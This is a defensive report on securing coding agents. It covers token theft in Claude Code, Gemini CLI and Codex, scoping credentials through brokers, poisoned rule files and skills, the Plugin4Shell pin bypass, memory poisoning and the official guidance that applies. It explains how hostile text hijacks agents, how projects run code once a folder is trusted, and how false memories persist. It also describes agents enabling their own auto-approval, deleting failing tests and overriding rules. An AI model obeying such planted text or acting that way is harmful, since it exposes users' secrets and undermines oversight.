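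Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) counts three flaws in Claude Code and one in each of the others:

| Agent | Secrets within reach | What else an attacker could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | API keys and GitHub tokens | Run code on the build machine and read its files |
| Google's Gemini CLI | API keys and GitHub tokens | Change the tool's main repository, and through it affect organisations that use the tool |
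| Codex | None reported | Leave instructions that a later agent run would follow |

The Gemini flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The token belonged to the process that had started the agent, and the separation between that process and the agent failed. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* explains that the Codex flaw affected a workflow that looks for duplicate issues. One agent could write a file in a shared workspace, and a second agent then treated the file as trusted instructions. The sandbox protected a list of important paths, but it applied the list incorrectly and left this file writable.

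All three vendors fixed the flaws before Novee published. Anthropic paid Meged for several rounds of findings, but he says he learned from each patch where to look next. In the last round he recovered secrets with "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". He thinks the harnesses have a structural problem, because they approve an action as safe at one stage and don't check again when a later stage uses the result. Google's advisory calls its fix an "Update to the Trust Model", which is closer to his view than a list of separate bugs would be.

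Novee also found configurations similar to the vulnerable ones in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media, which took the figure from another news report. The figure does not measure attacks, and some of those projects may already be safe because they use the fixed versions. Novee benefits from publicity for such findings, but the vendors' fixes and Google's advisory make the flaws hard to dispute.

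Anthropic's patches closed particular ways of getting a secret out of the job. If the job had held no useful secret, Meged would have had nothing to recover in any round. An agent that sorts issues may need permission to add a label, but it doesn't need a token that can change the code.

### Limiting what a token can do

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Teams can limit them in several ways:

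| Limit | How it works | What a hijacked agent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource | The service accepts the token only for named repositories or records | Damage those |
| Action | The token covers only listed operations | Misuse those operations |
| Audience | Only one service accepts the token | Misuse that service |
| Lifetime | The token stops working at a set time | Act before then |
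| Proof of possession | The sender must also prove that it holds a matching private key | Use the key, if the key is within its reach |

A short lifetime helps most against a thief who finds a token some time after it was issued. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token stolen at a random moment in its lifetime has half that lifetime left on average, or 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. But a hijacked agent can use a new token within seconds, so limits on which resources and actions the token covers matter more against that threat.

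Limits also have to apply to each request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on the authorisation decisions made then. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can use account functions that should need a fresh check every time. The Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job ends and extra rights that last only for the sub-task that needs them.

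A team can separate read and write credentials so that the stage that reads hostile text has no write access through its credentials. An agent can investigate with a read-only token, and a program can obtain a write token after the agent has stopped. However, a hijacked agent with a read-only token for private code can still read that code and may have another way to send it out. For a public repository, the agent may not need a token.

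### Brokers and the requests they permit

A credential broker is a program that makes requests to a service for the agent, so that the agent never holds the secret. The proxies that guard the GitHub token in Anthropic's cloud sessions and add a team's model key work on this principle. A request goes through four steps:

1. The agent sends the broker a request that contains no secret.
2. The broker checks the request against rules that the agent can't change.
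3. If the request passes, the broker attaches the credential and sends it to the service.
4. The broker removes any secrets from the reply and returns the rest to the agent.

The broker has to run somewhere the agent can't inspect. In the Gemini flaw, for example, the agent could reach a token held by another process on the same machine. In comments to NIST, Project Navi proposes running an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers.

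A broker can keep a token secret from an agent and still let an attacker misuse it. Suppose the broker attaches a project's token to any request to comment on an issue. A hijacked agent never sees the token, but it can post a link to a malicious download in the project's name, or post private text it has read. The attacker is more limited than someone with a copy of the token, because they can act only while the agent is running, only through the broker and only as often as the broker allows. But a single permitted request may do as much harm as the same request made with a stolen token.

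How much a broker helps therefore depends on how narrow the permitted requests are:

| What the broker accepts | What a hijacked agent can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Any request to the code-hosting site | Everything the token permits |
| Any comment on any issue | Post false advice or private text anywhere in the tracker |
| One comment on the current report | Post false advice or private text once |
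| One of four fixed replies on the current report | Choose the wrong reply |

Fixed replies work well for sorting reports, but an agent can't write a patch by choosing from a short list, so a maintainer still has to read the patch.

The rules should also cover where the output will go. As Meged told Help Net Security, reading a file is no longer harmless if the next stage publishes the output. A broker that approves the read and the public comment separately could miss this, so it should block an agent that has read private material from posting publicly.

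Some tasks will need more access than the broker allows. SpruceID, which makes digital-identity software, proposes sending these requests to a person or another authorised agent, in a form that makes sense without the surrounding conversation. A second agent is a poor choice if it reads the same hostile text. If the original agent is running unattended, the broker should refuse the request, as the sandbox does.

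### Limits that the service enforces, and revocation

A service can refuse a harmful request even when the token would otherwise permit it. For example, a branch protection rule on a code-hosting site can require that changes to the main branch go through a pull request that another person has approved. Unless the rule exempts the account, it applies whether the request comes from the agent, the broker or someone using a stolen token from another machine.

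Spending caps are useful when each request is reasonable but the total isn't. A hijacked agent could start hundreds of cloud machines with requests that all pass the broker's checks, and the cap would stop it at an amount the team can afford to lose. With delayed deletion, the service hides deleted data at once but keeps it for a set period, perhaps two weeks. The deletion can then be reversed if somebody notices in time and the agent can't shorten the delay. The other limits also work only if the agent can't change them, and an administrator's token can often switch off branch protection or raise a cap.

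Aikido Security also advises teams to restrict GitHub tokens by network address. A stolen token then won't work from elsewhere, but an agent running at the permitted address can still use it.

GitHub now checks code that Claude and Codex write in its repositories for security flaws, known problems in new dependencies, and exposed secrets such as API keys (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). If it finds any, the agent tries to fix them before finalising the pull request. These checks are worth having, but they may miss hostile code that doesn't resemble any known flaw.

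When a team suspects a hijack, it should revoke the agent's credentials first and investigate afterwards. This is much easier if each agent has its own account, because nobody has to work out which colleagues and programs share a token. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without asking the issuer whether it has been revoked, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Agents should also not be allowed to create credentials, because a hijacked agent could make itself a new key before the team revokes the old one. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it.

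### NIST's proposed standards

Most of these measures predate AI agents, and NIST wants to build on the existing standards for them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outline a project to show how organisations could use them. The February concept paper covers identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to users, logging their actions and tracking where their data came from. It lists these standards, along with MCP, which uses OAuth to authorise agents:

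| Standard | What it could do for agents |
| --- | --- |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give a running program a cryptographic identity |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that carry limited rights |
| OpenID Connect | Tell a service who the user is and what they agreed to |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove agent identities across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decide access from the attributes of users and resources |

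NIST's August post also covers newer work, including DPoP, which lets a token's sender prove that it holds a key. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permitted action in more detail than an ordinary token does, and Transaction Tokens are meant to reduce rights as one agent delegates to another.

One question in the concept paper is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. This is easier for the bug-report agent because its unpredictable work, the investigation, needs no rights on any remote service. The agent needs a right only to open the pull request, which is an entirely predictable step.

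NIST has not yet turned the concept paper into a finished guide. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project is still planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and will publish more material as it is ready, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" means "super intelligence"; the concept paper used "AI"). The first phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so open-source projects that receive patches from strangers' agents will wait longer for advice.

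### The bug-report agent's credentials

Suppose the maintainer's login to the code-hosting site is a broad personal token with no expiry date. A hijacked agent that held it could:

- read every private repository she can open, including her employer's
- write to the library's branches and merge pull requests
- create releases on the site, even without the separate token for publishing packages
- post and edit comments in her name
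- change the branch rules and add new access keys, if she is an administrator

The team can replace it with a token that covers one repository, lasts at most an hour and is used only to open a pull request. The agent's machine doesn't hold this token either. After the maintainer has read the patch, the outside program that exports it requests the token under the agent's own account, then revokes the token once the pull request is open.

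A single GitHub token can't limit an agent to pushing branches and opening pull requests, because the permission to push a branch also lets the holder merge pull requests and create releases. The team can instead keep the agent's branches in a fork, a separate copy of the repository. The program that holds the credentials then uses one token to write to the fork and another to open pull requests on the original repository. GitHub's pull-request permission also covers editing and reviewing other people's pull requests, so the program has to refuse any other use of the second token. The branch rules should require approval from a named maintainer, so that the agent's account can't approve a change.

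A fork also makes automatic tests safer, because GitHub by default withholds the repository's secrets from tests of changes from a fork. Some workflow settings undo this.

With the disposable machine and the new credentials in place, the worst outcomes from the threat model change as follows:

| Worst outcome before | What a hijacked agent can do now |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a hostile release | Propose hostile code, which reaches users only if maintainers merge and release it |
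| Steal logins, keys, the release token and private code | Read the public code and the report |
| Leave a program running on the laptop | Run a program until the machine is destroyed |
| Write hostile code to the main branch | Propose it in a pull request |
| Run hostile code with a build server's or reviewer's access | Run it in tests without secrets, or on a reviewer's machine if they try the branch there |
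| Post private text or false advice in public | Put false claims in the patch, where the maintainer may catch them |

An attacker would also gain little by stealing the pull-request token, because strangers can already open pull requests on a public library. The agent now has about as much authority as the people whose reports it reads, which satisfies Willison and Bista's rule of thumb. However, reviewers may trust a change more when it comes from the project's own account than when it comes from a stranger.

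NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may find and use forgotten credentials. The maintainer should therefore revoke her old broad token, issue narrower ones for her own work, and move the release token to the release service.

An agent that reads ten hostile texts a year has an estimated 0.9% chance of being hijacked each year, as calculated earlier. With the old tokens, that was roughly the chance that an attacker could publish to every user. Now a maintainer must also merge the attacker's patch. If maintainers caught nine in ten hostile patches (an illustrative figure), the chance of hostile code reaching the main branch would be about 0.09% a year, and a second maintainer would still have to approve the release.

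## Plugins, instruction files and memory

The estimate of 0.09% a year assumes that a hostile text affects only the session in which the agent reads it. This is mostly true because the machine is disposable. But the harness also loads some text repeatedly, across sessions, as instructions on how to work. If an attacker gets a sentence into those instructions, the agent may act on it even while fixing bugs that the attacker didn't report.

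### What the harness loads as guidance

| Channel | What it holds | Who can change it | When the agent reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project instruction file | The project's conventions and commands | Anyone whose change the maintainers merge | At the start of a session in that project |
| Skill | Instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task | Its author, or whoever now controls its repository | When a task calls for it |
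| Tool description | An account of what a connected tool does and how to call it | Whoever runs the server | Whenever the tool is available |
| Memory | Notes saved from earlier sessions | The agent, using anything it has read | When a note seems relevant to a new task |

A plugin is a package that can install several components at once. GitHub lists skills, hooks, MCP servers and custom agents among the parts of a Copilot plugin. Red Hat (2026) points out that every part of a Claude Code plugin gets the user's full permissions. A skill may call a command that runs a script that contacts a server, even though the user approved only the installation.

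These files and packages create three risks, which need different controls:

- **Steering:** text leads the model to request a harmful action.
- **Code at load time:** a program starts when a project or plugin loads, without any decision by the model.
- **Loosened settings:** a change to a configuration file removes a restriction, such as the need for approval.

A model that resists prompt injection is harder for attackers to steer, but that resistance doesn't stop code that runs before the model has read anything. Attackers who steer a model can also get it to loosen the agent's settings. In one publicly catalogued flaw, text in a project's files could get GitHub Copilot to turn on automatic approval of its own terminal commands. Write-protecting settings files prevents the agent from changing them this way.

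### How well planted instructions work

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, tested whether attackers could steer coding assistants through rule files, which are instruction files that developers often download from strangers. They wrote 314 hostile instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In each test they put a poisoned rule file into one of five real codebases, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary coding task, and recorded which commands ran. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84% and were similar across programming languages.

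The figures measure how often an attack works once a developer has imported the file, not how many files are hostile, although the article describes this as measuring prevalence. On prevalence, Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, mentions a later analysis that confirmed only 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%.

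The two counts differ partly because Snyk's critical issues include exposed secrets, which an honest author can leave in by accident. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157, so a single campaign could change the lower rate a lot. A team that picked ten skills at random would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one with a critical issue, but only a 1.6% chance of getting one that researchers would confirm as malicious. Real teams don't choose at random, and neither count shows whether popular skills are safer.

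The success rates are probably lower today, because the models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. But the improvement may be smaller than the Trajectory Labs results suggest. Training can teach a model to ignore instructions in a web page, but developers import rule files because they want the agent to follow them.

Liu and colleagues found that existing defences fail in several ways. Some attacks took effect before a warning appeared, and others changed the settings that controlled the warning. Removing terminal access did not fully prevent attacks, because developers may run the files an agent writes. Liu and colleagues recommend structurally separating instructions from data, but this would do little against a hostile rule file, which would be treated as trusted because the developer added it.

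### What trusting a folder grants

Before working in a folder, coding agents often ask whether the user trusts it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed that in both Codex and Claude Code, a trusted project could run its own code after the user granted trust but before their first request, without the model responding or the user approving a shell command. In Codex, the project could define a local MCP server, which started as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, project settings could affect a program that the harness runs automatically at start-up.

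Codex already had a control for the most obvious route, a project's command hooks. It skips each hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition, and it requires a new review if the definition changes. But the review doesn't cover the contents of a script that the definition refers to, and Datadog Security Labs got the same effect as a hook without declaring one.

Trusting a folder gives the project permission to run code with the user's rights. Anthropic took a similarly broad view of trust when it rejected Wiz's report about misleading approval dialogs. Most users probably think they are agreeing to something narrower, such as letting the agent read and edit the files. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a flaw that let a downloaded project run code outside the sandbox after one keypress, or after none on a build server, where there may be nobody to ask.

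Datadog sells a product that watches for such behaviour, but attackers already use this method. In a campaign Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and a code editor then ran a task from them. Three malicious packages also installed start-up hooks for Claude Code. Trent notes that hooks like these can remain after the user uninstalls the package, because they are stored outside it.

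The maintainer of the bug-report library has to trust her own folder. If she then checks out a contributor's branch there to try a change, the agent may load the contributor's version of these files under the trust she already granted.

### What pinning promises

A plugin that was harmless when reviewed can change afterwards. Pinning is meant to keep users on the reviewed version. A marketplace reviews one Git commit (a saved snapshot of a repository) and lists its hash, a 40-character identifier calculated from the commit's contents. A different snapshot has a different hash, so users should get exactly the reviewed code even if the author later changes the plugin.

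In September 2026 the company Air Security disclosed a flaw, Plugin4Shell, that broke this guarantee in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a successful install of the pinned version. This allowed remote code execution (RCE), meaning an outsider could run programs on the user's machine.

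The commit check has to happen on the user's machine, because the agent downloads the code from the plugin's repository and the marketplace can't inspect what arrived. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the downloaded commit with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the substituted code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without them clicking anything.

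The attack requires control of a plugin's repository. For three of the four agents, the repository must also be on a hosting site that permits the substitution. GitHub blocks it, but Bitbucket and privately run servers don't. Air Security therefore goes too far when it claims that anyone who installs marketplace plugins in a major coding agent is exposed. The company also sells a plugin marketplace and filter that it says were unaffected. Repositories do change hands, though, and in separate research the company reported 925 skills in active use that had been taken over from their original maintainers. It says these skills reached 134,000 agents.

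### How the vendors responded

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared Air Security's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June | Fixed, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which Air Security verified in August | Fixed, and the changelog names the change |
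| GitHub Copilot | GitHub says its own site blocks the substitution | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and won't patch it | Will stay vulnerable |

Trent's account, published on 26 October, mentions no later fix for Copilot. That is weak evidence, because he mostly repeats the position in September.

GitHub's answer covers only plugins hosted on its own site. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's documentation confirms that plugins can come from any Git address but describes pinned installs as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". Until GitHub adds the check to Copilot, that claim is true only if the hosting site prevents the substitution.

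Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning. Antigravity therefore avoids the flaw but also seems to lack the guarantee that pinning is supposed to give.

A team can't rely on a security scanner to find the affected versions. Digital Matters found no vendor advisory and no CVE, the public identifier that scanners use to recognise a known flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a similar case in OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, where a hostile MCP server could run code on some Windows machines while the user was logging in to it. The maker fixed the flaw in September without a CVE or an advisory, and said malicious servers were outside its threat model. Someone on the team therefore has to check each agent's version by hand and decide which servers are safe to connect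 to.

### Approving what the agent loads

The team should keep a list of the plugins, skills and MCP servers its agents may use, and block everything else. Each entry should give the name, source repository and exact version, because a familiar name may now belong to someone else. In Copilot, an organisation can set plugins and marketplaces centrally, and users can't override those entries locally. A small project with no central administrator can put the list in the program that starts the agent's disposable machine.

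Pinned versions belong on the list only if the agent verifies what it receives. For skills, which are often short text files, a simpler option is to copy the reviewed version into the team's own repository and load it from there, so that the original author can no longer change it. However, the team must then bring in any fixes itself.

Pinning a plugin to a commit keeps the code in that commit from changing, but that code may still be unsafe. A pinned plugin can also connect to a remote MCP server whose operator later changes the tool descriptions. Background updates should be off for anything that reads hostile text, so that someone reviews each new version before it is installed.

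Maintainers should review changes to instruction files as if they were code, because one added line can affect every later session. They should read the raw text, since a formatted page may hide part of it. Liu and colleagues cite research, highlighted by OWASP, in which three hidden lines in a skill file made an agent leak a developer's server keys. For the bug-report agent, the program that exports patches should also reject any change to an instruction file, because fixing a bug rarely requires one.

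Agents shouldn't automatically load anything from an unfamiliar project. Datadog advises developers to be as careful about trusting a project as they would be about running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. It provides a search for suspicious settings but warns that a clean result doesn't prove a project is safe, since an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses. A build server that runs an agent on a stranger's proposed change should load the agent's instruction files and settings from the main branch.

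### How a stranger's text becomes a memory

Instruction files change only when somebody edits them, but many memory systems write new entries after each session without anyone's approval. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email with a false claim that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might also forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

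In the systems they tested, this happens in four steps:

1. The agent reads the outsider's text in a tool result.
2. When the session ends, the memory system saves facts or summaries from the whole record, including tool results.
3. In a later session, it retrieves the entries that seem relevant and puts them in front of the user's request.
4. The agent treats the false preference as something the user told it.

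Yang and colleagues write the saving and retrieval steps as

*M*<sub>t</sub> = *U*(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>, *τ*<sub>t</sub>)  and  *c*<sub>t</sub> = *ρ*(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>)

*M*<sub>t</sub> is the memory after session *t*, *τ*<sub>t</sub> is the record of that session, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the user's request, and *c*<sub>t</sub> is the set of memories added to that request. The record shows which words came from the user and which from a tool. But *U* may rewrite and merge those words, and if it drops the information about who wrote them, *ρ* cannot recover it.

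Five open-source memory systems were tested on 155 sequences of tasks, some of them 60 sessions long, against an attacker who could only add text to one tool result. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees, and tailoring the text to the memory system raised attack success by about 2 to 31%. The single insertion matters because an earlier attack, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a system that removes duplicates would prevent.

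The tasks involved office work, travel, banking and chat, so the results don't give a rate for coding agents. Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside content can get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store made-up memories about the user.

Deleting a false preference from the agent's memory may not be enough. If the agent has already acted on it, the record of that session can produce a second entry that describes the behaviour as something the agent has done before.

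### Keeping the origin of each memory

Filtering entries as the agent saves them is only a partial defence. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such filters were much less effective against attacks that went beyond writing a plainly false entry. An entry can look harmless when saved and do damage only in combination with another, or when a particular task comes up. Telling the model to be careful about what it remembers gave inconsistent results in *Hidden in Memory*. Detectors that the paper trained on models' internal activations separated poisoned examples from clean ones very well, but they were less accurate on models they hadn't been trained on. A team that rents a commercial model also usually can't see its activations, which these detectors need.

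A more dependable control is to store each entry's origin with it, such as the number of the bug report and the account that wrote it. The harness should record this, because a hijacked model could give a false source. An entry based on several texts should get the trust level of the least trusted one, just as a colleague's ticket that quotes a stranger should get the stranger's trust level. The program that retrieves memories can then leave out everything from outside authors when the agent is deciding how to work. Only showing the model each entry's origin would be much weaker. Recording origins also makes cleanup after an attack easier, because the team can delete every entry that came from a hostile report, including later ones derived from it.

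The bug-report agent can do without automatic memory. If a session turns up something worth keeping, such as a test that fails on certain machines, the maintainer can add it to the instruction file through a reviewed change. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving a lot of material makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. The bug-report agent probably loses little without automatic memory, since each bug report is a separate task.

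## What official guidance and law require before, during and after deployment

Most of the controls a careful team would put around the bug-report agent are not legal requirements. Three kinds of obligation bear on the team:

- A legal duty binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach.
- An official recommendation comes from a government body that has no power to punish anyone for ignoring it.
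- A professional norm comes from practitioners, and customers, auditors or insurers may insist on it.

Recommendations and norms can still affect what the law demands, because several laws require "appropriate" or "reasonable" security without listing controls. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, written by lawyers, predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may use a voluntary NIST draft to judge diligence. That possibility gives teams a reason to record which advice they followed and why they rejected the rest.

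### The six-agency guidance

The most direct official advice for teams that deploy agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released on 1 May. It sorts the risks into five categories:

| Category | What can go wrong | Example for the bug-report agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | The agent has more rights than it needs, or someone takes over its identity | It can use the release token |
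| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permissions or weak separation let an attacker in | A plugin keeps rights it received at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | It deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault |
| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | A false summary from the sorting agent misleads the one that writes the patch |
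| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | The log shows only the maintainer's account |

The agencies classify prompt injection as a behavioural risk but mainly recommend limiting privileges. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

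For the agents an organisation does deploy, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend:

- the minimum privileges for the task, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions and no ability for agents to change their own rights
- separate environments for high-risk agents, without write access to logs
- monitoring of tool calls, memory and privilege changes, with independent systems that compare the agent's reports with the logs
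- human approval before high-impact actions

A case from August shows why the term "low-risk task" is hard to apply, even to booking a gym class. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

### How to read the demand for human approval

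The agencies call human oversight an essential prerequisite, but that is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands. A team that read the guidance as requiring an approval prompt before every action would get many interruptions and little protection.

The text supports a narrower reading, in which a person approves a few serious actions and other controls limit the damage when that person makes a mistake. It reserves approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, and leaves the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. It also recommends overlapping controls, so that no single one has to work every time, and tells organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. There is little evidence on how well people review a release or a large deletion, as opposed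 to a single command, so the other controls matter even for those decisions.

One of the agencies' examples, network egress, fits this reading badly. They list it with system resets and the deletion of critical records as an action that may need approval, but an agent may open hundreds of connections in a session, and nobody could review each one properly. Having a maintainer approve changes to the list of permitted destinations can serve the same purpose.

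The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions together, but this adds little protection if the agents have all read the same bug report.

### OWASP's lists and NIST's missing agent overlays

The six agencies tell organisations when to use an agent and how to govern it. OWASP's guidance is a professional norm, and its cheat sheets name the files and build settings that developers should protect. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which the agencies list as further reading, has separate entries for goal hijacking, tool misuse, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning and attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent. Because of that last entry, a team that starts from the list is more likely to treat the person who approves actions as a possible target.

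The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that maintains a widely used list of security controls, has released guides that extend the list to language models, agents and MCP. It wrote them with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*. Both companies sell products in this area, so a team should check whether it needs a recommended control before buying a tool to provide it.

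NIST plans more precise guidance in the form of overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a standard baseline. An agent overlay could specify which controls a team should apply and how to adjust them. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

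No draft of either agent overlay had appeared by early December 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. In October NIST replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order, so finding a draft may require searching for both terms.

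The agent overlays may not suit small projects even once they are published. The predictive AI outline from NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has already put in place the "moderate" baseline, a long list of controls designed for federal systems. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption. Unless it adopts one, a volunteer project would need to do a lot of groundwork before the overlay became useful.

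### The October incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent escapes its operator's control. CISA and the NSA had already co-written the May guidance, although the National Law Review (2026) calls the October publication the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they are especially for those whose agents are unreleased and have reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to deployers.

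The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, so the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection.

If a hostile bug report gets the agent to send out a token, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If the agent searches for a token on its own initiative because a test keeps failing, and uses it against the team's rules, that is a control incident. The distinction helps a laboratory find out whether its model's behaviour was at fault. It doesn't help much in the first hours of a response, because someone who sees a token leave the network can't know why until they find out what the agent had read and whether any of it caused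 the action. A deployer should therefore use the same containment steps for both kinds of incident and classify the event later.

An executive at the security company Mitiga criticizes the definition in a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He also objects that the practices call for monitoring the model, harness, host and network, but leave out identity systems and access tokens. His company benefits if businesses worry about this gap, but the gap matters for deployers because an agent that runs on a vendor's servers may leave traces only in the logs of the services it signed in to, and none on the team's own machines.

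NIST's plans for ordinary deployers are at an earlier stage and have no deadlines. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans separate guidance on incidents involving agents and may revise its logging guide. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the current guide as written for every organisation's incident response teams, so the update should be more useful to deployers than the October document.

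### Legal duties and whom they bind

No law in this table was written specifically for coding agents:

| Law | Who has the duty | Main requirement | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and design and maintain secure products | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
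| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and those that process it for them | Security appropriate to the risk | Since 25 May 2018 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, Section 5, and state laws | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices, and in many states reasonable security for personal data | Now |

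#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds the manufacturer of a coding agent. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. The manufacturer's design duties include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, a small attack surface and security updates.

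A team that only uses an agent has none of these duties for that agent, but it becomes a manufacturer if it sells its own software. Volunteers who publish a free library outside any commercial activity are not manufacturers. A foundation that supports such a library for commercial use may have lighter duties as an "open-source software steward". Companies that build the library into their products remain responsible for those products and must tell the maintainers about any vulnerability they find in the library.

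It is unclear how the Act applies to prompt injection. The Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment. If a model's tendency to obey hostile text counts as one, probably no current agent could comply, since all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition failed at least once. If it doesn't, a vendor might not have to report attacks that exploit it. A workable interpretation would treat the missing boundary around the model as the vulnerability. The flaw that let plugins bypass version pinning is an easier case because it was an ordinary software error. If attackers exploited a flaw like that today, the vendor would probably have to report it within a day of finding out.

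#### Article 15 of the AI Act

The bug-report agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, a category the Act reserves for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and for AI in certain regulated products. The CV-scoring system that the hidden line misled would normally qualify. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

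Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a CV seems to be an input of that kind, although no court has ruled on this.

Article 26 separately requires the deploying organisation to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The organisation can also become a provider without intending to. A company that tells a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants may have changed the system's purpose enough to take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15.

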